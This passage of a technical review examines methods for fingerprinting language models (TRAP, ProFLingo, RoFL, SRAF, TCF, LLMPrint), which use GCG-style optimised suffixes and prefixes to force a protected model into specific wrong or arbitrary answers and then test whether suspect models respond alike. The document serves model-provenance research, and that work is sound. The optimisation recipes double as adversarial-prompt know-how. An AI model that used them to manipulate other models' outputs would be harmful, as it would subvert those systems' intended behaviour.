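To see how much the list mattered, they optimised new sets of 100 suffixes with weaker restrictions. The table shows how often other models produced the four-digit target.

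| What the search may not use | Suffixes for Llama 2 7B chat | Suffixes for Guanaco-7B | Suffixes for Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything on the full list | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Digits only | 1.35% | 0.62% | 1.41% |
| No restriction | 3.82% | 0.96% | 0.83% |

If nothing is banned from the suffix, the search can include the target number itself, and any competent chatbot might then repeat it. With only digits banned, one suffix optimised on Llama 2 for the target 4713 contained "forty sevenones" and "XIII". Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713 when given this suffix, and a person who knew that it concealed a number could probably have guessed it too. For Vicuna, banning only digits gave more false positives than banning nothing, but the difference is about five suffix-model pairs, so it may not be meaningful.

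Even the full list does not block every hint about the target number. Among the suffixes that Gubri and colleagues published, one for 8152 contains "eighht" and one for 9275 contains "nineth". The search apparently assembled these misspelt number words from permitted fragments, and each matches the first digit of its target. The suffixes could still have low false positive rates, since one digit is only part of the answer, but the hint makes the response less specific to the protected model.

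### Sampling settings and system prompts

A service running an exact copy of a model can still get different answers from it, for example by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks unlikely tokens more often. Gubri and colleagues optimised suffixes for Llama 2 7B chat and tried temperatures from 0 to 2. The hit rate stayed at or above 81% for temperatures below 1, which covers most ordinary use, and then fell. At a temperature of 2, the model failed to produce a valid four-digit number 35.2% of the time, so an operator who hid a copy this way would also make the service worse.

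Another common setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Changing it never brought the hit rate below 90%.

Changing the system prompt caused more problems. The team tried eight prompts besides the model's default, including ones for a Shakespearean writing assistant, an Xbox support agent and a tax adviser. The suffixes worked fairly well under some and poorly under others, so a failure to match is weak evidence that a service runs a different model.

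All of these tests left the model's weights unchanged. TRAP's original results therefore don't show whether it can recognise a fine-tuned copy.

### How ProFLingo works

Jin and colleagues considered a case that TRAP had not tested, in which someone fine-tunes an open model, hides its origin and offers it as a service. Their method, ProFLingo, pairs each of 50 easy questions with a wrong target answer. For example, the target for "Where does the sun rise?" is that the sun rises in the north. For each question, a search finds a prefix that makes the protected model give the wrong answer. The full prompt is the prefix, the words "simply answer:" and the question.

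Fine-tuned versions of a model often use new prompt templates, the fixed text that a chat service puts around each message. Jin and colleagues therefore optimised each prefix under two templates at once, by minimising

Σ −log P(target answer | h[prefix, "simply answer:", question]), summed over the templates h.

One template introduces a conversation between a curious human and an artificial intelligence assistant, and the other presents the message as an instruction for a task. A prefix must work in both to reach a low loss, so the search is less likely to produce one that depends on the exact wording of either.

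The search for each 32-token prefix resembles GCG. In each of 256 rounds, the program randomly picks 16 replacement tokens for each position from the 128 ranked highest by gradient, which gives 512 candidates. GCG adopts only one swap per round, but this search can adopt swaps at several positions as long as the loss doesn't rise. Finding one prefix for Llama 2 7B took about an hour and a half on a single GPU, so a full set of 50 would take about 75 hours. Testing a suspect model only requires sending it the finished prompts.

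ProFLingo restricts the search in three ways:

- The prefix may contain only tokens that represent parts of words.
- It may not contain the main word of the target answer, such as "north".
- It must turn back into the same tokens after conversion to text.

The first two restrictions, like TRAP's list of banned words, are meant to exclude meaningful prefixes, which might mislead any model. The filter again misses some meaningful text, because the published prefix for the sunrise question contains "elnorte", Spanish for "the north" without the space. Jin and colleagues noticed the fragment "nort" but thought the remaining meaning too slight to mislead other models.

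People judged the answers. "North" counted as a hit, but a reply that the sun rises over the Atlantic Ocean to the north did not. When a suspect model used random sampling by default, the researchers made three attempts and counted a hit if any succeeded. This rule favours detection, because a model that gives the target on 10% of attempts gives it at least once in three attempts 27% of the time.

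### Results on Llama 2

Jin and colleagues tested the Llama 2 7B prompts on eight popular fine-tuned versions and eight unrelated models. For comparison, they built prompts with GCG and with ARCA, an earlier search method.

| Suspect model | ProFLingo | GCG | ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself, six templates | 0.92–0.98 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.54–0.94 |
| Eight fine-tuned versions | 0.18–0.58 | 0.20–0.68 | 0.16–0.52 |
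| Eight unrelated models | 0.00–0.04 | 0.04–0.16 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The first row supports optimising under two templates. ProFLingo and GCG did so and lost little when the template changed, while ARCA optimised under only one and fell from 0.94 to 0.54 at worst.

With all three searches, every derived model scored higher than every unrelated one, so the AUC was 1.0. The gap was much wider with ProFLingo. Its lowest score on a derived model was 9 questions out of 50, for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, and its highest score on an unrelated model was 2. With GCG, these scores were 10 and 8. An owner who had to choose a threshold before seeing the scores could easily have made a mistake with the GCG prompts.

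The lower scores on unrelated models probably come from the filters, since meaningless prompts contain less for those models to respond to. But ProFLingo also uses a different search method from the GCG baseline, and Jin and colleagues did not test the filters separately, whereas Gubri and colleagues had tested theirs.

ProFLingo gave similar results for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Eight fine-tuned versions scored between 0.14 and 0.32, and no unrelated model scored above 0.04.

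### What fine-tuning did to the hit rate

The hit rates on derived models are far below the rate of about 0.95 on the protected model. To see how quickly the signature fades, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 240,000 instruction-and-answer examples and tested it during training. They used a high learning rate and updated as many layers as possible to change the weights substantially.

The hit rate fell from 0.96 to 0.62 after 800 examples. The decline slowed after the first 40,000, and the lowest rate was 0.24, well above the 0.04 for unrelated models. These figures come from an automatic check for the target word in the first sentence of each answer, so they are less exact than the hand-judged ones.

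The curve suggests that the 50 prompts differ greatly in durability. About a third stopped working almost immediately, while about a quarter still worked at the end of the run. Light fine-tuning therefore removes part of the signature even when that isn't the goal, but removing the rest takes much more training. Meta's chat version, at 0.18, shows that a company with large resources can reduce the signature further.

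### Where does descent end?

Jin and colleagues put three models in a separate group called "related" and excluded them from the AUC calculation. Any assessment of how well ProFLingo works depends partly on whether that exclusion was justified.

CodeLlama is the clearest problem. Meta made it by training Llama 2 on more than 500 billion further tokens, mostly code. Most of the field would call it a derived model because its weights come from Llama 2, but Jin and colleagues classed it as related because the extra training was longer than all of GPT-3's training. CodeLlama scored 0.06, or three questions out of 50, one more than the best unrelated model. Counting it as derived would leave the AUC at 1.0 but almost eliminate the gap between the scores of derived and unrelated models.

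Evidence that one model was fine-tuned from another can last longer in its weights than in its answers. Zhu and colleagues look for this evidence in the order of the units in each layer of a network, which is arbitrary. Two networks trained from different random starting points have unrelated orders, whereas a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two orders agree. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, including a descendant trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test requires both sets of weights, so an owner cannot use it on a suspect model that is available only through a chat service.

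The second related model, Llama 2 13B, scored 0.10. Meta trained it separately from the 7B version but with a similar method and data, so this score gives some idea of what similar training can produce without shared weights.

The third was Mistral-7B-v0.2. Prompts optimised on v0.1 worked on it for 35 of the 50 questions, a score of 0.70 and more than twice that of any of the eight fine-tuned versions. Jin and colleagues say that Mistral did not fine-tune v0.2 from v0.1, and they attribute the score to similarities in training, structure or data. They consider the case harmless, since only the owner of the original could train such a similar model.

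Another possible explanation is that Mistral started v0.2 from the weights of v0.1 and continued the training. Mistral describes v0.2 as "an update to our first open model with better context", meaning that it can handle longer texts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) lists two changes in the model's settings, a larger constant in the formula that encodes each token's position and the removal of a limit on how far back attention can reach. A developer can make both changes to a model that is already trained. The much lower score of Llama 2 13B also suggests that a shared recipe is not enough to produce 0.70, although that model also differs from its sibling in size.

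If v0.2 continues v0.1, 0.70 is a correct detection of a descendant and the label is wrong. If Mistral trained v0.2 from scratch, the result is a false positive stronger than every true positive in the Mistral test, which would mean that repeating a training recipe can reproduce most of a signature. Both sets of weights are public, so a test like that of Zhu and colleagues could help determine whether v0.2 continues v0.1.

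Version numbers do not show whether two models are independent. The study of guardrail probes found that the base models v0.2 and v0.3 have identical weights apart from the vocabulary tables, which grew from 32,000 to 32,768 entries. Wu and colleagues therefore list a clinical model named after v0.2 among the derived models of v0.3. A tester who treated every new version as an independent model would count correct matches as errors.

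The argument that only the owner can train such a similar model rules out just one kind of mistake, in which Mistral accuses itself of theft. But suppose a company built a product on v0.2, and Mistral suspected it of using v0.1 under different terms. The prompts for v0.1 would probably work on the product, so Mistral could not tell from a high hit rate which version the company had used.

### Later tests by other researchers

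In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Wu and colleagues tested TRAP and ProFLingo on 32 suspect models. TRAP's prompts produced none of their target answers in Guanaco, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama, or in Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. ProFLingo scored 0.14 on Guanaco and 0.12 on Zephyr. However, its prompts for the first Llama scored higher on an unrelated model, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 (0.20), than on Guanaco. In the original experiments, no unrelated model scored higher than a real descendant.

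The researchers compared the two methods with their own, which adds a marker to a model before release. They also used a temperature of 1.0 for every model, while Jin and colleagues used each model's default settings. The difficulty remains despite both points, because an owner doesn't control the suspect model's settings, and eight unrelated models are too few to show how high an unusual one might score.

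TRAP was little better than guessing when Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it with three-digit targets to look for descendants of Llama 3 8B, in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. It flagged 59.6% of the versions that others had trained further, but also 50.0% of comparable models with a different origin. For versions with compressed weights, the figures were 79.2% and 59.4%.

The original false positive rate of less than 1% and the rate of 50% are not directly comparable, because Gubri and colleagues counted single answers, while Hu and colleagues counted models flagged by the complete test. Small error rates add up over many questions. If an owner tries 100 three-digit suffixes and flags a model after one match, the chance of a false accusation from luck alone is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. With ten independently random answers to each suffix, it rises to 63%. An owner who uses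 many suffixes must therefore require more than one match.

### Identity and descent

TRAP's score of zero on Guanaco, a fine-tuned model, is the correct result if the test is meant to identify one exact model. It is a failure only if the test is also meant to detect models fine-tuned from the original.

Yang and colleagues suggest that TRAP recognises only the exact model because it optimises under one prompt template, whereas ProFLingo uses several. This explains part of the difference, since a suffix that depends on one template may fail when a fine-tuned version uses another. But other differences between the methods could matter as much. TRAP requires one specific number out of thousands of equally good alternatives, so a small change in the model's probabilities may be enough to change a digit. ProFLingo accepts any wording of its target, a wrong answer that is usually one of a few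 obvious possibilities, such as a compass direction. This tolerance also makes unrelated models more likely to match by accident.

Gubri and colleagues also describe their search as deliberately narrow. They attribute the lack of transfer to the exact target, the banned words, the use of a single model and the large number of steps. In a further experiment, they replaced the single model with two, optimising four-digit suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together. The suffixes worked on 84.8% of attempts with Vicuna and 81.8% with Guanaco, and never on the other eight models. Since Vicuna and Guanaco share a parent, an owner might be able to make TRAP better at detecting fine-tuned versions of a model by including a few of them in the search. The experiment doesn't show whether such suffixes would also work on a third descendant left out of the search.

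ProFLingo's hit rate can also help distinguish an original model from its fine-tuned versions. Llama 2 7B scored at least 0.92 under all six templates, and none of the popular fine-tuned versions exceeded 0.58. A rate near 1 suggests the original model or a very lightly altered copy. A low rate such as 0.10 is harder to interpret because it could come from a heavily trained descendant, a separately trained sibling or an unrelated model that happens to be easy to mislead.

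### One string for each question

TRAP and ProFLingo both use input-specific triggers, not ones that are universal over inputs. All 100 TRAP suffixes for a given length go with the same request, and each was optimised for that request and one number. Each ProFLingo prefix is specific to one question and one wrong answer.

Gubri and colleagues write in the TRAP paper that their suffixes "are not universal", meaning that the suffixes don't transfer to other models. Wallace and colleagues use "universal" for triggers that work across inputs. ProFLingo comes slightly closer to their objective than TRAP does, because it adds up the loss over two inputs, but those inputs contain the same question and differ only in the template around it.

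An input-specific string is easier to find because the search has to change only one answer. It also lets the owner choose a target answer that would be very unlikely without the string. However, each additional test question needs its own search. If a suspect model gives the target answer to the sunrise question, this shows that it responds to one unusual text as the protected model does. Neither team tested a string on any question other than the one it was made for.

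## What makes a trigger signature survive changes to the model?

Fine-tuning makes ProFLingo's signatures much weaker, probably because each string depends on the exact weights of one model. Newer methods try to reduce that dependence. Some search for strings using related models as well as the protected one, and one of these also starts the search from text that fine-tuning is unlikely to affect. Another method requires the target answer to be much more likely than the alternatives.

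### Searching on several related models at once

Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *RAFP*, present a method that they first called RoFL and have since renamed after the paper's title. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAP-SM*, present one that they have since renamed SRAF. Both methods optimise each string on the protected model together with a few models derived from it, by minimising

Σ −log P_M(target | h, prompt), summed over the models M and the prompt formats h.

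If a token swap helps on the protected model but does more harm on related models, the summed loss rises, which counts against the swap. The finished string should therefore rely on behaviour that the models share, and a derived model the owner has never seen will probably share it too. The related models are usually called shadow models, the term used in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). The owner can download some if the protected model is open, or make them by fine-tuning if it is unreleased.

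Shadow models are derived from the protected model, unlike the two copies of BiDAF that Wallace and colleagues used. The search can therefore use any peculiarities of the original training run that later training leaves intact.

### RoFL and rare text

RoFL makes each prompt in three steps:

1. Draw the first few tokens at random, and let the model continue with tokens that it considers very unlikely.
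2. Let the model answer this gibberish, always taking its most probable next token, and record the answer as the target.
3. Run GCG on the gibberish to make that answer more probable across the protected model, the shadow models and several system prompts.

Tsai and colleagues run 20 search trials because a trigger from a single run often fails on derived models. The target is the model's own answer to gibberish, so the search only has to strengthen an existing response, whereas ProFLingo has to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The target is also arbitrary, so an unrelated model is unlikely to produce it.

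Rare text should help because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to text like the training examples. Tsai and colleagues support this with a bound on what one training step does to the log-probability of the recorded answer:

|change| ≤ ηL² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)] + O(η²).

- η is the learning rate, and L is the largest size that any gradient can have.
- ρ is the share of fine-tuning examples whose prompts are as rare as the signature's.
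- n is the number of examples in the step.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- O(η²) is a remainder that shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls.

A training step moves the weights along the average gradient of its examples. The better this average lines up with the gradient of the recorded answer, the more the step shifts that answer. Examples as rare as the prompt may line up perfectly, but there are few of them. The gradients of the other examples point in many directions, so their effects on the answer nearly cancel.

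Suppose one example in 1,000 is rare, a step uses 1,000 examples, and δ is 0.05. The bracket is then about 0.087, and rare examples contribute only 0.001 of it. Nearly all the protection comes from the cancelling, which the proof assumes by taking the average alignment of ordinary examples to be close to zero, and a sceptic would want that assumption shown to hold. The bound also covers only one step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and small shifts in the same direction add up. The bound is therefore a reason to try rare text, but it doesn't guarantee that a signature will survive.

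Tsai and colleagues made ten prompts for each of four models (Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) and fine-tuned each model on five datasets. When the search included two shadow models, every prompt worked before fine-tuning, and between 93% and 100% worked afterwards. Ordinary GCG strings, made on a single model for a preset target, worked in only 23% to 63% of cases after fine-tuning.

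That comparison makes ordinary strings look more fragile than they are. GCG succeeded in only 25% to 80% of cases on the original models, and on Llama 2 7B its success rate fell only from 25% to 23% after fine-tuning. Most of the difference between the methods therefore comes from GCG failing to find a working string, and much less comes from strings that stop working after fine-tuning.

Tsai and colleagues found that shadow models mattered more on models that other people had fine-tuned. Prompts optimised on Llama 2 7B alone still worked 95% of the time on the team's own fine-tuned versions, but they averaged 18% on nine public versions and failed completely on five of them. Adding shadow models raised the average to 60%, with scores ranging from 20% on Meditron, a medical model, to 100% on a Japanese model. The team's own fine-tuning evidently changed the model too little to represent what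 other developers do.

ProFLingo averaged 44% on the same nine models and beat RoFL on Meditron with a score of 60%. It also scored 10% (only one answer, since each test had ten prompts) on two of five unrelated models, while RoFL scored 0% on all five.

### Choosing the shadow models

Much like ProFLingo, the first version of SRAF uses questions with wrong target answers, such as that bees make tomato sauce. Xu and colleagues searched for suffixes on Llama 2 7B, its chat version and a Chinese version together, then repeated the search with some of these left out. The first three columns below are versions of Llama 2 7B that they fine-tuned on public instruction datasets, and the last two are public models.

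| Models in the search | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly | Vicuna 7B | WizardMath 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B only | 33% | 5% | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| The two shadow models only | 33% | 0% | 17% | 42% | 0% |
| All three | 46% | 67% | 58% | 58% | 63% |

Searching on all three models helped in every column. SRAF's advantage over ProFLingo, which searches on one model, was much smaller. SRAF averaged 58% on the same five targets, compared with 56% for ProFLingo. SRAF's scores were steadier, ranging from 46% to 67%, while ProFLingo's ranged from 30% to 74%.

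Joint optimisation makes a trigger harder to find because the same string must work on all three models. Some of the 24 searches never converged, and in later tests on merged models the hit rate never exceeded 71% (17 prompts).

The published suffixes also contain many hints at the target answer. The one for tomato sauce includes "Tomatoes", and the one that makes a model call water "salt" includes "Salt" twice. The filters in TRAP and ProFLingo exclude most such words. In later tests with a revised prompt design, hit rates on eight unrelated model families were almost all below 5%, and the highest was 6%, on Llama 3.1.

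The best evidence for joint optimisation comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who added a shadow model and two chat templates to ProFLingo's search and measured the change in hit rate.

| Model derived from Llama 2 7B | ProFLingo | ProFLingo with joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| WizardMath 7B | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Version trained on human preferences (DPO) | 0.28 | 0.82 |
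| Chinese version | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Finance version | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Llemma 7B (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The search used none of these models. The gain on CodeLlama is notable because Jin and colleagues had found its instruction-tuned version almost indistinguishable from unrelated models. However, the table covers only derived models, so the stronger prompts might also work better on unrelated ones.

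The shadow model in that experiment was a version of Llama 2 7B that other developers had pruned to 2.7 billion parameters by removing parts of the network. It was a better helper than the Chinese version or CodeLlama, although its weights resemble the original's less. WizardMath, whose weights are very similar to the original's, was a poor helper. Xu and colleagues suggest that a pruned helper forces the search to rely on the largest and most important weights, which other changes also tend to leave in place. A helper that is nearly identical to the original provides little information about which details are disposable.

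Adding a pruned helper and two templates also worked on newer models. For Ministral 3 8B, it raised the hit rate on the model's reasoning version from 0.18 to 0.68. For Qwen2.5 14B, it raised the hit rate on the coding version from 0.18 to 0.62.

Some kinds of pruning still erase the signature. When Xu and colleagues removed the 5% of Llama 2's parameters that a formula rated least important to the loss, the hit rate was 0.14 without helpers and 0.72 with them. When they removed groups of weights by size alone, nearly every string failed, whatever helpers the search had used. Including a particular compressed model in the search produced strings that worked up to 90% of the time on that model but not on other compressed models.

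### Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting

Wu and colleagues' method from August 2026, targeted counterfactual fingerprinting (TCF), constructs every prompt from the protected model alone, without shadow models. "Counterfactual" refers to an answer that the model would not otherwise give, here the multiple-choice letter to which it assigns the lowest probability. For each question, GCG searches for a prefix that makes the model choose this letter, and stops once the letter is probable enough.

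In the main experiments, the questions come from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions. GCG optimises each 20-token prefix for at most 200 steps. The hit rate covers 20 prompts, five each from chemistry, engineering, health and physics.

Restricting answers to one of four letters raises the rate of accidental matches. If a strange prefix made a model guess at random, the model would match the target a quarter of the time, compared with once in 10,000 for TRAP's four-digit numbers. TCF therefore depends on a difference between two substantial match rates.

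### How large must the margin be?

Wu and colleagues measure the strength of each prompt in log-odds. If a model gives the target with probability q, its log-odds are

L = ln(q / (1 − q)).

An even chance gives 0, and q = 0.95 gives about 2.94. The margin Γ of a prompt is the smaller of two numbers, both measured on the protected model:

Γ = min{L with the prefix, −L without the prefix}.

Suppose the model chooses the target 4% of the time without the prefix and 97% of the time with it. The log-odds are −3.18 and 3.48, so the margin is 3.18, the smaller of the two in absolute value. A large margin means the target is very unlikely without the prefix and very likely with it.

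A derived model will usually respond to the prefix a little less strongly than the protected model. The drift, ε_D, is an upper limit on how far the derived model's log-odds with the prefix fall below the protected model's. Since the protected model's log-odds with the prefix are at least Γ, the derived model's are at least Γ − ε_D.

Ideally, an independent model would respond to the prefixed question as the protected model responds to the plain one, without producing the target. In practice, the prefix may make the independent model more likely to produce the target too. Let ε_I, the accidental transfer, be an upper bound on how far the independent model's log-odds of the target with the prefix exceed the protected model's without it. The protected model's log-odds without the prefix are at most −Γ, so the independent model's with the prefix are at most −Γ + ε_I.

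To turn log-odds back into a probability, use σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The derived model hits the target with probability at least σ(Γ − ε_D), and the independent model with probability at most σ(−Γ + ε_I). Since σ always rises with x, the first is larger whenever Γ − ε_D > −Γ + ε_I, which rearranges to

2Γ > ε_D + ε_I.

Wu and colleagues measured drift and transfer on real models. A drift limit of 2.97 covered 90% of the combinations of derived model and prompt, and a transfer limit of 3.98 covered 90% of the combinations of independent model and prompt. The two limits add up to 6.95, and the margin must exceed half of that, about 3.48.

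| Margin | Hit rate of a derived model | Hit rate of an independent model | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 0.51 | at most 0.73 | none |
| 4 | at least 0.74 | at most 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 5 | at least 0.88 | at most 0.27 | 0.62 |

A margin of 5 requires the protected model to choose the target less than 0.7% of the time without the prefix and more than 99.3% of the time with it.

The guarantee also holds only if the suspect model stays within both limits. The owner can't check this, because measuring drift or transfer requires knowing how the suspect model behaves and whether it is a copy. Even among the models Wu and colleagues measured, a tenth of the combinations exceeded each limit. If we assume nothing about the outcomes of those combinations, the average gap at a margin of 5 could shrink from 0.62 to about 0.46. A heavily altered copy might exceed the drift limit on most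 of its prompts.

The prompts in the main experiments don't always seem to meet the theory's requirements. With a margin of 3, the protected model should give the target at least 95% of the time. Its hit rate was 1.00 and 0.90 for the two Qwen models, but only 0.65 for Llama 3 and 0.60 for Mistral. Either many of those prompts had small margins, or the probabilities that guided the search did not match the answers that the scoring program later read. For Llama 3 and Mistral, the support for TCF therefore comes from the measured results rather than the theory.

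### Why stronger optimisation can backfire

The formula treats the transfer limit as fixed, so it seems to favour the largest possible margin. But Wu and colleagues found that transfer can grow with the margin. On Qwen3 1.7B Base, the prompts with the largest margins also worked more often on independent models, and the gap was widest for prompts with somewhat smaller margins.

A string that only just changes the answer may exploit something peculiar to the protected model. As the search continues, it may add tokens that push many models towards the same answer letter, for example by resembling an instruction. Stopping early avoids some of this. Prefix length involves the same trade-off, and moderate lengths best distinguish models derived from the protected model from unrelated ones.

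### Results on four protected models

Wu and colleagues compared TCF with TRAP, ProFLingo and ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when the question changes slightly. The table gives the number of derived and independent models in each test and each method's AUC.

| Protected model | Derived | Independent | TCF | ZeroPrint | ProFLingo | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Instruct | 9 | 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.929 |
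| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 12 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13 | 11 | 0.944 | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.759 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| Average | | | 0.986 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.793 |

The derived models include versions fine-tuned for particular tasks, adapted to other languages, trained by reinforcement learning, pruned, or merged. An AUC of 1.000 doesn't show how far apart the two groups are, and the hit rates behind TCF's results are much closer together than the AUCs suggest.

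| Protected model | Its own hit rate | Derived, average | Derived, lowest | Independent, highest | Independent, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Instruct | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

With 20 prompts, each answer changes the hit rate by 0.05. For Qwen3 Base and Mistral, a single answer separates the weakest derived model from the strongest independent one. If a model's true hit rate is 0.40, its measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 across sets of 20 prompts, so the score could easily be less than perfect on a new set.

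In all four model families, derived models kept an average of 68% to 75% of the protected model's hit rate. Llama 3 and Mistral therefore start with weaker signatures but do not lose them faster. As with RoFL, much of the apparent durability depends on how well the original search worked.

The two failures on Llama 3 were an Italian version, which scored 0.30, and a version with half its weights pruned, which scored 0.35. Four independent models also scored 0.35. A threshold low enough to catch the Italian version would also flag six of the nine independent models whose scores Wu and colleagues published. TRAP, the weakest method overall, separated the pruned version from all nine.

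All the protected models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems. Wu and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves and did not include RoFL or SRAF. Some differences between methods depend on which models they counted. The per-model scores they published for Mistral leave out two of the eight independent models, and ProFLingo's AUC calculated from those scores is about 0.89 instead of 0.825.

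### Merging and sampling

Both newer methods, SRAF and TCF, seem to survive model merging well. Xu and colleagues combined Llama 2 7B with WizardMath in nine proportions. Under simple merging, SRAF's hit rate stayed between 63% and 71%, while ProFLingo's fell from 100% to 42% and TRAP's from 42% to 0% as the share of WizardMath grew. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen3 1.7B Base and Qwen3 1.7B Instruct in various proportions, and TCF's AUC stayed at 1.0.

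In both tests, however, the second model was a relative of the protected one. SRAF's prompts worked on 63% of questions for WizardMath alone, so the result could hardly fall much lower in any mixture. Both tests are realistic, because developers normally merge models that share an ancestor. Averaging the weights of separately trained networks rarely works, since their units are in unrelated orders. It is harder to protect a fine-tuned model than its public ancestor. If someone merged the fine-tuned model with a sibling, the sibling's weights would dilute the behaviour that sets the protected model apart.

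Random sampling did little to weaken trigger signatures at ordinary settings. RoFL's hit rate stayed close to 100% at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7 and dropped slightly at temperatures above 0.8. TCF's AUC on Qwen3 Base stayed above 0.91 at every temperature tested and close to 1 at every top-p setting.

### Distillation and a commercial service

Distillation trains one model on another's answers without copying any weights. Tsai and colleagues list it among the changes that could erase RoFL's signatures. Wu and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Mistral's answers to 2,472 multiple-choice questions without signature prefixes. The student's agreement with Mistral on new questions rose from 49% to 68%. TCF's AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88, while the other three methods' AUCs stayed at 0.50 or fell.

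There was only one student, so an AUC of 0.88 means that it outscored seven of the eight independent models. Part of the rise might come from the student following the instruction to answer with one letter more often, because TCF counts an unreadable answer as a miss. A second training run makes that less likely to be the whole cause, since the student's accuracy rose only from 0.66 to 0.72 while the AUC rose from 0.31 to 0.88. The experiment lacked a control student trained on another model's answers. If that student's score on Mistral's prompts also rose, the rise would not be specific to training on Mistral's answers.

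If the effect is real, TCF can detect distillation, but a match alone can't show that anyone took the weights.

Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct through OpenRouter, a commercial multi-model service. The protected model scored 0.294, and three unrelated models scored 0.118, 0.063 and 0. The AUC was 1.0, but the test included no derived models. The protected model's score was also below the 0.35 that four independent models had reached in the main Llama 3 test, so a threshold set from those results would have missed an exact copy. TRAP did better, scoring 0.45 on the protected model and 0 on all three unrelated models, which fits its design as a test for one exact model.

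### Many small preferences

A method that Hu and colleagues call LLMPrint replaces TCF's 20 strong prompts with 300 weak ones. Each prompt asks the model to output a random word and ends with an optimised suffix. For each suffix, the owner picks two tokens and uses GCG to make the protected model slightly prefer one of them as its first word. If z₊ and z₋ are the model's scores for the two tokens before it converts them to probabilities, the loss is

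−log σ(z₊ − z₋) + α|z₊ − z₋| + β max(0, log Σ e^(z_k) − z₊),

where the sum covers every other token k in the vocabulary, and α and β set the weight of each term. The first term makes the model prefer the chosen token, the second keeps that preference small, and the third keeps all the other tokens from crowding out the pair.

TCF's theory implies that a small margin should not survive fine-tuning, and many individual preferences probably don't. The method therefore relies on testing many preferences. If an unrelated model matched each preference independently with probability one half, its score over 300 prompts would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. A derived model that kept only 60% of the preferences would be more than three standard deviations above that average. Real models share training data and don't meet these assumptions, so Hu and colleagues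 set the threshold from the measured scores of models with other origins.

LLMPrint's evaluation tested five protected models against 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed ones, a much larger pool than TCF's. Using only the models' text output, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned models and 81% to 98% of the compressed ones, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. Its AUC for fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B was 0.980, compared with TCF's 0.944 on a different and more varied set. The derived models it missed had often lost much of their general ability. The missed models derived from Mistral scored about 20% lower than the original on standard tests, so a thief would gain less from a copy altered that far.

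The models from other origins all descend from the other four protected models, so the pool is less varied than its size suggests. If a sixth base model were unusually easy to control, all of its descendants could produce false matches, and this test would not reveal the problem. Measuring 300 small preferences from text takes about 100 queries per prompt, or 30,000 in total, whereas TCF needs 20.

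## Can context-independent triggers profile a model's overall behaviour?

The signature methods for language models described so far make a separate string for each question or target and test it only with that question or target. If a trigger is universal over inputs, the owner of a protected model could attach it to hundreds of unrelated prompts and measure how far it shifts the answers on average. The average shifts for several such triggers would form a profile of the model's general behaviour, which the owner could compare with a suspect model's profile.

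Wallace and colleagues used universal triggers to study what models had learned, not to tell models apart. In 2022, researchers tried using such triggers to tell image classifiers apart.

### Universal perturbations as fingerprints of image classifiers

Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, wanted a test to detect model extraction, the unauthorised distillation of a company's classifier through its public service. The test also had to avoid flagging classifiers trained independently for the same task on similar images.

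It relies on universal perturbations, the small vectors that change a classifier's label for almost any image. To compute one, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a vector v of zeros and go through a set of images. Whenever an image keeps its label after they add v, they find the smallest extra push that takes it across the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier is equally inclined towards two labels. They add this push to v, shrink v if it exceeds the size limit, and continue until v changes enough labels. Another approach uses gradients to solve

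max over v of (1/N) Σ loss(xᵢ + v), with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

which is the form that *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) gives.

Peng and colleagues compute v on the protected classifier, where it changes more than 80% of labels. They then make and compare fingerprints as follows:

1. Sort the training images into 100 clusters, using the protected classifier's last layer, and take one image from each.
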